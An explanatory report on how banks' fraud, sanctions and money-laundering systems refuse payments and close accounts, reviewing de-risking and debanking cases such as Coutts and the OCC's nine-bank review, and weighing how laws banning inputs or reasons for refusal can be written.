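# Automated payment refusal and the limits of banning inputs

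## How automated systems refuse payments and close accounts

Automated payment refusal is the use of software to decline a payment, hold money, turn away an applicant or close an account. Banks, card networks and payment companies use it partly to limit their fraud losses and partly because the law requires them to look for money laundering and not to do business with anyone on a sanctions list. Most of the software uses a model to score how risky a payment or customer appears, based on data about them, and blocks the payment if the score passes a threshold.

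These systems also refuse payments from honest people and close their accounts. Some of these people suspect that the real reason was their religion, their politics or a lawful but unpopular trade, and lawmakers have often responded by listing information that the decision may not use. Whether such a list changes who gets refused depends on how the refusals come about and on what can be inferred from the remaining data.

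Suppose a customer sends £40 every month to a mosque. An *input* (also called a feature) is any piece of data that the bank gives its model, such as the £40 amount. A *trait* is a characteristic that a rule says must not cause refusals, such as the customer's religion. A *proxy* is an input that reveals a trait without naming it. The payee's name is a proxy here because it indicates that the customer is Muslim, even if no field in the bank's records contains that word. A *refusal* occurs when the bank declines the payment, holds it or closes the account, and it is a *false refusal* if the payment and the customer were legitimate.

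### A card payment

Suppose the same customer buys an £80 pair of shoes from an online shop. The shop passes the card details to a payment processor, the company that handles its card payments. The processor sends the request through the shop's bank (the acquirer) and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer's answer returns by the same route, usually within a couple of seconds.

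The shop could offer card payment only because a processor or acquirer had accepted it as a merchant. To vet a business, the processor or acquirer considers a description of it, its website, its owners' identity, its expected sales and its record of disputed payments. The card networks also keep shared lists of merchants whom other acquirers have dropped. The result is usually a category rather than a fine-grained score. The acquirer gives the business a four-digit code for its type of trade and places it in a risk tier, and many processors publish lists of trades they will not take. Vetting needs no proxy for a lawful trade, because the trade itself is the main input. One refusal at this stage stops every card payment to that business. If the acquirer accepts the merchant, the code is attached to each later payment and becomes an input to other companies' scores.

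When a customer clicks "pay", the processor first scores the transaction for risk. Visa's *Acceptance Risk Score* (2024) describes one such product, which uses device, identity, account and transaction data to score every transaction in less than a second. Trying six different cards from the same laptop in one morning would raise the score. If the shop's settings then drop the order, the request may never reach the issuer, in which case the bank will have no record of it when the customer calls to complain.

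An order that passes the earlier checks then receives a fraud score from the issuer's system. The version that Visa (2024) sells to issuers scans more than 500 attributes and two years of account history, and Axios' *Minute by minute*, an advertisement that Visa paid for, puts the scoring time at 20 milliseconds. Each issuer decides which scores lead to a refusal, using a separate Visa tool to set its own risk strategy and tolerance. One bank might decline every payment that scores above 90, and another might decline any above 70 if the shop is abroad. In Visa's outline of the process, the issuer's rules decline the payment during authorisation, and a fraud alert reaches the issuer's case-management system within seconds. Staff become involved at this last step, after the customer has been refused.

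### A bank transfer

Later the customer sends £2,000 to a cousin abroad. The bank scores the transfer for fraud much as it scores card payments, using inputs such as whether the payee is new and whether the phone is the customer's usual one. Two other checks matter more for this transfer.

The first is sanctions screening, which compares names. Software takes the names of the sender, the recipient and the banks along the route, often with the free-text reference as well, and matches them against government lists of people and organisations with whom business is illegal. Exact matching would miss too much, because a name written in Arabic or Russian has several spellings in Latin letters. The software therefore scores similarity, and anything above, say, 85% stops the transfer until an analyst has compared dates of birth and addresses. A customer who merely shares a name with a listed person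 can meet the same hold on transfer after transfer. A name is also a strong proxy for ethnicity and religion, and no bank can delete it from a check whose whole purpose is to compare names. (Card purchases mostly skip this step. Banks screen the cardholder when the account opens and again when the lists change.)

Transaction monitoring, the automated search of payments for signs of money laundering or other crime, usually runs after the money has moved and covers weeks or months of history. *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), a factsheet from the European Banking Authority, reports that banks use AI to find anomalies in patterns such as amounts, frequencies and counterparties. Banks also consider what customers told them when opening the account, such as occupation and expected income, so a student who pays in £9,000 of cash in a month will probably set off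 an alert. Many of these systems still consist of fixed rules. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, told the US Treasury that rules appeared more common in money-laundering checks than in fraud detection, although some firms were experimenting with transformers, the type of model behind chatbots, which can learn from raw payment histories.

An analyst reviews the alert and either dismisses it or files a suspicious activity report, which confidentially informs the authorities of a possible crime. The bank may not tell the customer that the report exists, and this limits what it can later say about a closure. A US bank normally has 30 days to file after detecting the suspicious facts. The report is not a finding of guilt, and filing it does not oblige the bank to end the relationship. But many banks review an account for closure after repeated filings, because such customers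 take up staff time and are awkward to explain to a supervisor. FinRegLab warned that mistaken flags can stop people from completing important transactions and, in extreme cases, lead to closed accounts. People make most of those closure decisions, but the software determines which accounts they review.

| Refusal point | Who sets the threshold | Time taken | Does a person see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
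| Merchant vetting | The processor or acquirer, within the card networks' rules | Minutes to weeks | Often, for trades that the firm treats as high-risk |
| Processor's fraud score | The merchant, or the processor on its behalf | Under a second | Seldom, though some shops check borderline orders by hand |
| Issuer's fraud score | The issuer | Milliseconds | Not before the refusal |
| Sanctions screening | The bank sets the similarity level; governments write the lists | Seconds without a match, hours or days with one | Yes, after a possible match |
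| Transaction monitoring | The bank, under its supervisor's eye | Days to months | Yes, before any report or closure |

### Why banks prefer to refuse

A threshold is a business choice. If the bank lowers it, the bank stops more crime and also more honest customers; if it raises it, both numbers fall. Write *p* for the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* for what the bank loses by letting a fraud through, and *C* for what it loses by refusing an honest payment. Refusing is the cheaper course when

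*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If the issuer bears the fraud loss on a $100 card payment, *L*, the loss from approving a fraudulent payment, is about $100. Depending on how the cardholder proved their identity, the shop may bear that loss instead and face the same trade-off. *C*, the cost of refusing an honest payment, is mainly the lost fee, perhaps $2 on a US credit card and much less in the EU, where the law caps such fees. The fraud probability above which refusal is the better choice is therefore 2/102, or about 2%. On these figures, the bank does best to refuse a payment that is 97% likely to be honest, because the 3% chance of fraud is above the threshold.

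Banks know they lose customers this way. An irritated cardholder may switch to a different card, perhaps for good, and Visa promotes its issuer tools partly as a way to increase customers' loyalty and spending. If the risk of losing a customer raises *C* to $20, the threshold rises to about 17%. But banks have less reason to hold back from refusing a payment when they have less profit to lose, so this risk protects a frequent traveller with a premium card far better than someone with a nearly empty current account.

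For bank transfers, UK rules have increased *L* directly by requiring banks, since October 2024, to reimburse most scam victims who authorised the transfer themselves, up to £85,000 a claim. With money laundering, the bank's loss is a penalty unrelated to the size of the payment. TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 over failures in its controls, agreed to pay about $3 billion. A bank weighs the risk of such a penalty against the modest yearly profit from one ordinary account, and closing the account also saves the cost of investigating its next alert. The bank does not count the harm a refusal does to the customer, such as a missed rent payment, unless the law or a complaint makes it do so.

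### Why most refused payments are honest

Because fraud is rare, even a good model wrongly refuses many payments. The base rate of a property is the share of a population that has it. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, a base rate of one in a thousand, and that a model catches 80% of the fraud but wrongly flags 0.5% of honest payments.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
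| Refused | 800 | 4,995 | 5,795 |
| Allowed | 200 | 994,005 | 994,205 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 5,795 refusals, 4,995 (86%) are false, even though the system is working as intended. There are 999 honest payments for every fraudulent one, so the 0.5% of honest payments wrongly refused outnumber the 80% of frauds caught by about six to one. To reduce false refusals to half of all refusals, the bank would have to cut the wrong-flag rate from 0.5% to 0.08% without missing any more fraud. Overall accuracy is useless as a guide here because this model is right about 99.5% of payments, while a model that refused nothing would be right about 99.9%.

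For that reason, the card industry tends to use the false positive ratio, commonly the number of honest payments flagged for each fraudulent one. In the example, this ratio is 6.2. Visa's marketing describes an issuer whose ratio, counted by number of payments, fell by 90% within eight months of adopting Visa's rule-writing tool. If the bank in the example achieved the same fall and still caught 800 frauds, about 38% of the payments it refused would be honest.

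The bank might not try very hard to reduce false refusals. If each payment is $100 and each false refusal loses the bank $2 in fees, the original model prevents $80,000 of fraud and costs the bank about $10,000. The model would lose the bank money only if each false refusal cost more than about $16.

The 86% also makes it harder to judge whether a bank obeys a ban on using some trait. One honest customer's refusal is weak evidence that the trait caused it, since there would be thousands of false refusals even if the trait played no part. Real unfairness is hard to detect among them. If the wrong-flag rate for one religious group were 1% instead of 0.5%, its members would have twice as many false refusals per payment, but no single refusal would look different from the rest.

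### How widely banks use machine learning

Machine learning, in which a model derives its own rules from past data, has been used in fraud detection for decades, according to FinRegLab. Recent surveys by central banks and regulators find that nearly every large bank uses some form of AI, but the headline percentages count any use, including software that summarises documents. In September 2025 the EBA put the share of EU banks deploying AI at 92%. In February 2026 ECB Banking Supervision gave a figure of more than 85% for the large euro-area banks it supervises. In the UK, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the regulators cautioned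 that the samples differ.

Figures for fraud detection alone are lower. *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the University of Cambridge with the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and others, found that 58% of financial firms were using AI to detect fraud, at pilot stage or beyond. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the previous UK survey, found that 33% of 118 firms used AI to detect fraud and a further 31% expected to within three years. That sample included insurers and fund managers, which handle few card payments, so the share among card issuers was probably higher. ECB Banking Supervision also recorded a strong increase in AI uses, including fraud detection, at European banks between 2023 and 2024.

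The figures on AI use in money-laundering checks come from companies that sell the software. FinTech Global's *How banks are using AI in financial crime and compliance* reports a survey by the vendor Hawk in which 22% of banks regularly used AI for transaction monitoring and 16% for sanctions screening, while every respondent reported at least some AI use against fraud. Banking Exchange reported an earlier survey by the software company SAS and ACAMS, a professional body for anti-money-laundering specialists, in which 18% of 850 members had implemented AI or machine learning. Vendors have an interest in showing that the market has room to grow, but the low figures fit FinRegLab's account of a field that still relies largely on rules.

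The surveys can also make automated decisions seem rarer than they are. In the 2024 UK survey, only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decision-making, but this figure counts systems, so a fraud-scoring model that stops millions of payments counts once. In 2026, DIGIT reported that 2% of the firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed broadly autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), and no more than 9% expected to let agents initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within a year. But a fraud-scoring model can refuse a payment in 20 milliseconds without being an agent.

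Many of the systems come from outside suppliers. In the 2026 UK survey, third parties provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, and 34% of respondents cited limited transparency into external AI as a constraint. According to FinRegLab, even very large institutions rely partly on vendors' models for fraud and anti-money-laundering work, because a vendor can draw on patterns from many institutions. A bank that buys its score may not know every input behind it, which makes a rule about inputs hard to obey. Many firms are also unlikely to notice a problem in the results, since Garvey and colleagues found that about two-thirds of them were not monitoring their AI for bias or arbitrary discrimination.

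## What the record of de-risking and debanking shows

Few firms check their own models for bias, so the public evidence about unfair refusals comes mostly from surveys, lawsuits, and internal papers that customers or regulators obtained. Two terms recur in this evidence. *De-risking* means ending or avoiding business with a whole class of customers instead of judging each one's risk. *Debanking* means closing or denying accounts or payment services, and people mostly use the word when they think the reason was political, religious or reputational. A bank that drops every gun shop because it fears bad publicity is doing both.

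### Money transmitters, charities and small banks

A money transmitter takes cash from, say, a Somali cleaner in London and pays it out to her mother in Hargeisa. It needs an account at an ordinary bank, which sees large sums leaving for a poor country and cannot easily tell who sent each part. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 such businesses that it would close their accounts, citing the risk of money laundering and terrorist finance. Some months earlier HSBC had agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion over failures in its controls. Barclays applied new criteria to the whole trade and did not accuse each transmitter of a crime. The decision drew public attention because the transmitters campaigned against it and Dahabshiil, the largest sender of money to Somalia, went to the High Court. The court ordered Barclays to keep Dahabshiil's account open until trial, and the two sides settled in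 2014.

A 2015 World Bank survey for the G20 governments drew replies from 82 money transfer companies, 25 banks and 13 governments. It found that 28% of the companies could no longer get banking services, as well as 45% of their agents, the shops that take in the cash. Companies that had just lost an account had more reason to reply, so these percentages may be too high.

The evidence on charities is more reliable. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017) is based on a random sample of 305 US charities that work abroad. Its publisher, the Charity & Security Network, campaigns for nonprofits working in conflict zones. Two-thirds of the charities reported trouble with banks. The most common problems were delayed transfers (37%), higher fees (33%) and unusual demands for documents (26%). Banks had refused to open an account for 10% of the charities and had closed accounts held by 6%, or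 about 18 organisations. With a sample of that size, the true share of closures could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 9%. A count of closed accounts would miss most of the harm, because a charity can keep its account and still have money for winter shelter arrive too late to be much use. When banks would not move the money, 42% of the charities reported carrying cash, which is more dangerous for their staff and harder for the authorities to trace.

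Banks also de-risk other banks. A correspondent bank holds accounts for foreign banks and makes payments for them in dollars or euros, and a small bank in Belize cannot pay an American supplier without one. In a second World Bank survey from 2015, about half of 110 banking authorities reported a decline in these relationships, as did about 60% of 170 local and regional banks and three-quarters of 20 large international banks, which were doing much of the cutting. The Bank for International Settlements also found from payment records that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments rose.

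The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023), which Congress had requested, named the same three groups as the main victims: small and medium-sized money transmitters, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks with few transactions. The Treasury consulted both banks and the customers they had dropped, and concluded that profitability was the primary factor in banks' decisions. Suppose a transmitter's account brings in $15,000 a year in fees, but the audits, site visits and extra monitoring cost the bank $25,000. The bank loses $10,000 a year even if every transfer is honest, so it can decide to close the account without suspecting the customer of anything.

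Banning inputs does little to change whether an account is profitable. A bank that drops every money transmitter serving Somalia cuts off Somali families without using anyone's ethnicity, religion or name. If a law made the bank delete the destination country from its records, the transmitters' accounts would still cost more than they earned, and the bank could no longer do the sanctions checks the law also requires. Cheaper checks, or clearer guidance on how much checking is enough, would do more for these customers.

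### Operation Choke Point

In the cases so far, banks were guessing what their supervisors wanted. The government was more explicit in Operation Choke Point, which the US Department of Justice began in 2013. The department's lawyers reasoned that fraudulent merchants need a bank to process consumers' payments, so pressing the banks would stop the fraud. They sent subpoenas to more than 50 banks and payment processors. In the first settlement, in January 2014, Four Oaks Bank of North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million over payments it had processed for a company serving online payday lenders.

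The anti-fraud campaign became a scandal after a second document drew criticism. This was a 2011 article for bankers by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller US banks, listing some 30 types of merchant that it associated with high-risk activity. It included both Ponzi schemes and lawful trades such as ammunition, fireworks, tobacco, dating services and payday loans. Lenders and gun dealers who then lost their accounts blamed both the list and the subpoenas. In May 2014 the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee published a report that used internal Justice Department documents to argue that officials had knowingly put lawful businesses at risk. The FDIC withdrew the list two months later.

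It is still unclear how many closures the operation caused. The FDIC's inspector general reported in 2015 that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the Justice Department's campaign, and found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks. But some bank executives told the auditors that they had taken the list as a sign of disapproval. A bank that reads a supervisor's list that way can drop an ammunition dealer without being ordered to and record the reason as "risk appetite". Outsiders then can't tell whether the decision reflected the bank's own judgement or the government's. The Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017.

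### The Coutts account and the UK figures

Nigel Farage, the British politician who led the campaign to leave the EU, announced in June 2023 that his bank was closing his accounts. The bank was Coutts, a private bank for the wealthy owned by NatWest Group. A few days later, the BBC reported that Coutts was closing them because he had fallen below its wealth threshold. Farage then used data-protection law to request the information Coutts held on him, and received about 40 pages. They included minutes from November 2022 in which the bank's reputational risk committee decided to drop him as a customer once his mortgage ended, and recorded that his public views conflicted with the bank's position as an inclusive organisation. *Reputation risk* is the danger that a customer will bring a bank bad publicity, as distinct from loss or crime. NatWest's chief executive, Dame Alison Rose, resigned after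 admitting that she had been the BBC's source.

Travers Smith, the law firm NatWest hired to review the affair, concluded that the decision was lawful and mainly commercial, because the account was losing money. It also found that the bank had considered Farage's views. Under a ban on closing accounts *because of* politics, Coutts could have cited the losses as its reason. A ban would have kept the account open only if it forbade giving politics any weight at all.

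The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, then asked 34 banks, building societies and payment firms why they had closed accounts between July 2022 and June 2023. None reported a closure that was primarily about a customer's political views. The most common reasons were that the account was inactive or that the firm suspected financial crime. But the firms classified the closures themselves, and "primarily" excludes closures in which political views were a secondary reason. The Coutts decision would not have counted as primarily political either, based on Travers Smith's findings.

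Most UK closures involved customers who were not famous. According to figures the FCA released under freedom-of-information law, banks closed about 45,000 accounts in 2016–17 and about 343,000 in 2021–22. In February 2024 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published replies from eight large banks showing that they had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, or 2.7% of the total. Many of those businesses had probably stopped trading or failed to return a form. Neither set of figures shows how many closures were mistakes, or how many began with an alert from transaction-monitoring software.

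### The Comptroller's review of nine US banks

The most detailed evidence on political refusals comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of US national banks. After an executive order by President Trump, the OCC demanded policies and customer files from the nine largest banks it supervises: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, BMO, Capital One, Citibank, PNC, TD Bank, U.S. Bank and Wells Fargo. Its preliminary findings (OCC, 2025) describe how these banks restricted nine kinds of business between 2020 and 2023.

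| Type of business | How many of the nine banks restricted it | Grounds in the banks' own papers |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic oil and gas | Most | Climate commitments |
| Coal mines and coal-fired power | Most | Protests, headlines, "social risk" |
| Firearms and ammunition | Several | Divided public opinion, association with gun violence |
| Private prisons | Most | Profit from incarceration and migrant detention, the industry's lobbying |
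| Payday lending, debt collection, repossession | No number given | Aggressive collection, effect on poorer people |
| Tobacco and e-cigarettes | Many | Bad press and activists' attention |
| Adult entertainment | Some | None given |
| Political committees and parties | Several | None given |
| Digital assets | Many | Often financial crime |

"Restricted" includes both outright bans on lending and requirements that a senior colleague approve the customer first, so a gun maker on a bank's list might still have got its account. Some restrictions were based on financial crime, which the law obliges banks to consider, but one bank restricted trades whose activities were legal but "contrary to [the bank's] values". Most of the restrictions on fossil fuels were public, because the banks had described them in their environmental reports.

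Some policies applied regardless of category. One bank escalated any relationship that could cause negative news coverage, and parts of another bank required closer review of customers that had experienced strikes, blockades or demonstrations. Rules like these let a company's opponents trigger a review by organising a protest outside its office.

The full report followed on 14 October 2026 and covered the period from 2020 to September 2025. By then the OCC had reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and received about 50,000 documents, some 420,000 pages, from the banks. The agency's announcement, *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), gives a cautious general finding that all nine banks had policies that *may* have led to customers losing access because of their beliefs or lawful business. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller, went further and called the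 report "irrefutable evidence" that the banks had discriminated. The individual cases support his claim for some customers at some banks.

At a press conference in Kentucky, summarised in *OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026), Gould described how the policies had spread. Executives first decided to avoid certain industries. Banks then built bureaucracies around those decisions, in which ordinary employees could cut a customer off or add so many procedural steps that the customer gave up. He gave the example of a firearms business that wanted help selling its shares to the public. One bank turned it away because the company's policies on lawful gun sales did not meet the bank's standards.

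Several of the cases involve conservative customers. Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, reports that in 2021 PNC refused credit to a media company whose conservative owners' opinions had worried the bank's staff. One employee called the owners' public views "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values". Devine (2026), in *Major banks closed accounts of MAGA, pro-life and other conservative groups*, reports that Wells Fargo staff pressed a payment processor to drop a religious nonprofit because of its views on same-sex marriage. The nonprofit's contract was with the processor, so it could have been refused without learning that Wells Fargo was behind the decision. Wells Fargo also declined to lend to two firearms businesses, partly because employees feared repercussions from the Biden administration.

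Capital One also refused customers on the left, including organisations that supported abortion rights and a public-education group whose political arm had endorsed Democrats. In one of these files, an employee noted that the organisation's political contributions were "about 95% Democrat", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Patriot Post's *Yes, the Big Banks Were Weaponized* (2026), a conservative commentary. Capital One turned away a gun-rights organisation too. A bank that refuses groups on both sides of the same arguments is probably avoiding controversy, not favouring a party. The customers are still refused, and a rule against *partisan* refusals would not cover refusals made to avoid controversy.

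Because the standard depended on public opinion, it changed with politics. Bank of America tried to revive its relationship with a private prison company after Trump returned to office, although Brown reports that the reputational risks had changed little. Similarly, the writer of a passage in JPMorgan's files expected that a retailer might become more mainstream, and so more suitable for JPMorgan to bank, as competitors took on the retailer's "extreme clients".

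That retailer's case is the most troubling for anyone enforcing a ban. JPMorgan declined it commercial services several times between 2021 and 2023, and employees afterwards removed references to its political orientation from internal records. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US banks investigated over accusations of political, religious discrimination*, a senior employee ordered the removal of the phrases "right-wing" and "very tasteless, gun-centric videos". The retailer's politics had already entered the decision, but the edited file would have looked neutral to an auditor. A ban on mentioning politics, enforced by searching files for political words, would encourage this sort of editing. The OCC could describe the change only because some trace of the original wording survived.

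WePay, a payment company that JPMorgan owned, is the clearest example of automated screening. Devine reports that its internal system regularly flagged "MAGA", "Make America Great" and "America First" in merchants' profiles, websites and transaction data. WBAP's *Federal Review Finds JPMorgan Unit Screened For ‘MAGA,’ Religious Terms* (2026) reports that it also flagged religious terms. WePay closed the account of a merchant selling pro-Trump goods, saying the goods promoted "hate, violence, or racial intolerance". In September 2021 it closed another after flagging items that included a Trump victory flag and a shirt calling President Biden illegitimate. The same year it dropped a nonprofit after discovering its positions on LGBTQ issues. It also halted payments for an event because of the organiser's social media posts, but later reversed that decision. JPMorgan's spokesperson told CBS News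 that WePay had not met the bank's expectations and no longer operates.

In some of the cases, politics did not cause the refusal, or no refusal took place. TD Bank's staff raised concerns about an anti-immigration nonprofit's views while considering its application for a federal pandemic loan, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify for the programme. The OCC accepted that anti-money-laundering duties can justify turning a customer away, but warned that banks could use those duties as a "pretext". A refusal can be both justified and a pretext, because a compliance officer who dislikes a customer can usually find an unexplained transfer if she looks hard enough.

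The OCC also acknowledged that it could not comprehensively quantify debanking or what it cost the affected customers. The agency searched the 100,000 complaints for possible cases, so that figure is not a count of political refusals. The OCC chose which cases to publish, and nobody knows how many conservatives, liberals or gun shops opened accounts at these banks without trouble. To show that a bank refused one group more often than another, the OCC would have needed the number of applicants and refusals in each group, but banks do not normally record their customers' politics.

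JPMorgan replied that its policies forbid political and religious discrimination and that it had improved its practices. It also agreed with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny had made the industry too cautious. Other banks referred Brown to their trade association, the Bank Policy Institute. The institute supported efforts to prevent such discrimination and welcomed supervision that focuses on material financial risk.

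Banks have an interest in blaming their supervisors for debanking, but others blame them too. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation*, pointed out that the 2025 findings do not address the regulators' own role, although the executive order accuses regulators of using their influence to encourage debanking. Wells Fargo's files on firearms loans suggest that the criticism is fair, since a reviewer there expected supervisors to press banks harder over such loans. Under the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-12* (2026), its examiners may no longer encourage a bank to drop someone over political or religious views.

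### Two disputes without an agreed cause

In the Capital One cases above, employees wrote their reasons down. A separate dispute at the same bank has no such agreed record. In 2021, after the January attack on the US Capitol, Capital One closed some 385 accounts linked to Donald Trump's businesses. The Trump Organization sued in March 2025 and said that the bank had acted on politics. Capital One says that it acted on concerns about money laundering. (Trump also sued JPMorgan and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, in January 2026 over the closure of accounts there, and JPMorgan denies that politics was the reason.)

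The timing fits either explanation. A bank that disliked Trump would have had a reason to close the accounts in early 2021, and so would a bank that was already uneasy about them and expected prosecutors to take an interest. Useful evidence would include the dates of the bank's alerts, whether its analysts had raised concerns before January 2021, and how it treated other property companies with hundreds of accounts and similar transfers. Some of this evidence may never become public, because suspicious activity reports stay secret even when the customer sues the bank, although a court can order the bank to hand over the underlying transaction records. This secrecy may prevent a bank from presenting all of a good defence, and it also lets a bank hint at confidential evidence that doesn't exist.

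The second dispute concerns thousands of people who are not named in the press. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, June 2026) reported that banks had abruptly terminated the accounts of more than 20,000 consumers in recent months, and illustrated the story with complaint data from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Experts believed that banks were responding to the Trump administration's restrictive immigration policies. If they are right, one part of the government was investigating account closures while another part's policies were causing them.

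The link is an inference, and complaints are an imperfect measure. Immigrants who fear the authorities may be especially unlikely to write to a federal agency, so complaints may undercount them. Complaints also rise when people hear that complaining is worthwhile. The OCC had added instructions for reporting debanking to its consumer website in 2025, and the subject was constantly in the news. Better evidence would compare closure rates at the same bank, among customers with similar balances, for those who opened their accounts with a foreign passport and those who used an American one. Even a clear gap would not show why the accounts were closed. A manager might have ordered a review of foreign customers, or a monitoring system might have flagged more transfers abroad, and either could happen without a field for immigration status in the data.

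The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened its own debanking investigation in October 2026, according to WBAP. The bureau's complaint files would be a natural place to look for debanked immigrants as well as debanked conservatives.

### How much of this is about AI

The record shows very little automated refusal. Where the evidence identifies who decided, it was a head office that stopped serving a line of business, a committee that discussed a politician, or an employee who wrote that a customer's views were unwelcome. WePay's screening system is the one clearly automated part of the published political cases. Press accounts say it looked for particular words, which a computer could have done in the 1980s. None of the cases shows a machine-learning model inferring someone's religion or politics and refusing them for it.

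The record is good evidence that human policies have caused unfair refusals, but poor evidence about how often models do, because of how the cases came to light. Farage could read the committee's minutes, and the OCC could read PNC's emails, because people had written down their reasons. A fraud model that gave higher risk scores to people who donate to mosques would leave only numbers, with no written reason from an employee, and the customer would see only a declined payment. Large political refusals are also more likely to attract lawyers and journalists than a declined £40 donation.

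The record can still help with drafting a *forbidden-feature list*, a rule that names the inputs or grounds a decision may not use. The table applies a hypothetical list to past cases, sorted by their most likely cause. This list bars political views, religion and lawful trade as reasons for refusal, and it applies to staff as well as software.

| Cause | Case | Could a forbidden-feature list have stopped it? |
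|---|---|---|
| Explicit category rule | Coal, firearms, tobacco and other restricted trades at the nine US banks | Yes, where the trade itself was the reason. A bank could still refuse over credit or legal risk. |
| Explicit category rule | Operation Choke Point | Partly. The list would have to bind supervisors too, since the pressure came from them. |
| Vague reputation standard | Farage at Coutts | Only if it barred giving politics any weight, because the bank also had a commercial reason. |
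| Vague reputation standard | PNC's media company, Capital One's advocacy groups, JPMorgan's retailer | Yes in principle. JPMorgan's edited records show how staff could hide a breach. |
| Compliance cost | Money transmitters, charities in conflict zones, small foreign banks | No. The customers cost more to check than they earned the bank. |
| Automated alert | WePay's search for political and religious terms | Yes for the words themselves, though staff could still find the same merchants by looking at their websites. |
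| Automated alert, possibly | Closures behind the 2026 complaints | Doubtful. Passports and transfers abroad can stand in for immigration status, and banks need both for legal checks. |
| In dispute | Trump-linked accounts at Capital One | Yes if the customer is right about the motive, no if the bank is. |

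## Writing the list of forbidden grounds

A legislator who wants to protect the customer making the £40 mosque donation can write the ban in five ways. She can forbid banks to use a particular input in a model, such as the payee's name. She can forbid them to refuse anyone because of religion or, more narrowly, to refuse in order to harm people of one religion. She can make a bank liable for refusing Muslims more often than other customers, whatever its reasons. Or she can list the grounds on which a bank may refuse and forbid all others. Most laws in force combine two or three of these, sometimes in one sentence, although an inspector needs different evidence for each.

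### Banning an input

The most literal input ban in force concerns gun shops. They used to share a four-digit merchant code with sporting-goods stores or miscellaneous retailers. In 2022 the International Organization for Standardization approved a separate code for them, which would have let payment companies monitor their sales. Tennessee responded with a law, in force since July 2024. According to Akin Gump's *SB 2223* (2024), it bars financial institutions from collecting firearm-related transaction data and lets citizens ask the state attorney general to investigate. Florida, Texas and several other states have also passed laws against the separate code, while California has made it compulsory.

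An inspector can check compliance with a ban on the code in minutes by reading one field in the merchant's record. But the issuer still receives the shop's name and town with each payment, and a name like "Main Street Guns & Ammo" shows what the shop sells. If the name is vaguer, the issuer can look the shop up in the federal firearms bureau's public list of licensed dealers, which includes addresses. The acquirer also has the website and business description it collected when it vetted the shop.

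The ban still makes a difference, because a separate code would let any issuer single out every gun shop in the country with one line of software. Without that code, a bank has to match names against a list, and the matching program is evidence that somebody wanted to find gun shops.

US credit law contains a broader input ban. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, implemented through rules called Regulation B, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex and several other traits. The official commentary on credit-scoring systems, reprinted in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), permits age as an input within limits, then states, "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." To check compliance, an inspector needs the complete list of inputs, which a lender that buys its score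 from a vendor may not have. The quoted sentence also does not stop a lender from using a surname, because a surname is not itself a prohibited basis.

The drafter could extend the ban to proxies, but EU data-protection law shows how broad such a ban can become. It generally forbids organisations to process data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this rule covers data from which someone could infer those traits. On that reading, a record of a donation to a mosque is protected data, and the bank cannot make the payment without processing it. The bank therefore needs an exception, and the argument shifts from what data it holds to how it uses them.

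### Banning a reason

Florida's statute 655.0323 (Florida Senate, *2024 Florida Statutes*, 2024) forbids a financial institution to "deny, cancel, suspend, or terminate" services "on the basis of" a person's political opinions, speech or affiliations. It does the same for religious beliefs, exercise and affiliations, except at institutions that claim a religious purpose. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2100*, enacted in 2024, copies most of this wording. Either law would cover an employee who rejects a customer over a Facebook post, even if no computer is involved in the decision and no file contains a forbidden input.

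The inspector has to find out what caused the decision, which is difficult. She would want the emails, the committee minutes and the files of customers with similar balances and alerts but different politics. If staff have cleaned up the record, as JPMorgan's did, the comparison with similar customers may be all she has. If a model made the decision, there are no minutes, and she would have to test whether the decision would change if the customer's religion were different, but the model's input data usually has no field for religion.

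A drafter also has to decide how much the forbidden reason must contribute to a refusal. Tennessee's act bars banks from refusing "on the basis of" politics or religion, but it bars insurers only from refusing "*solely* on the basis of" them, so an insurer with one other reason, however slight, is probably safe. US courts often read phrases like "on the basis of" to require that the outcome would have been different without the forbidden reason. Coutts, which was losing money on Farage's account, might also be safe under that test. A stricter ban needs words such as "in whole or in part". Tennessee's act uses those words, but only for what a bank must disclose when a customer asks why it refused him.

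Both states also ban using a "social credit score" based on a list of factors that includes lawful gun ownership, fossil-fuel production and failure to meet environmental or diversity standards. Neither state defines the term. If a fraud model gives extra points for purchases at gun shops, the customer can call the result a social credit score while the bank calls it a fraud score. Defining the term by the score's inputs rather than its purpose would settle the dispute.

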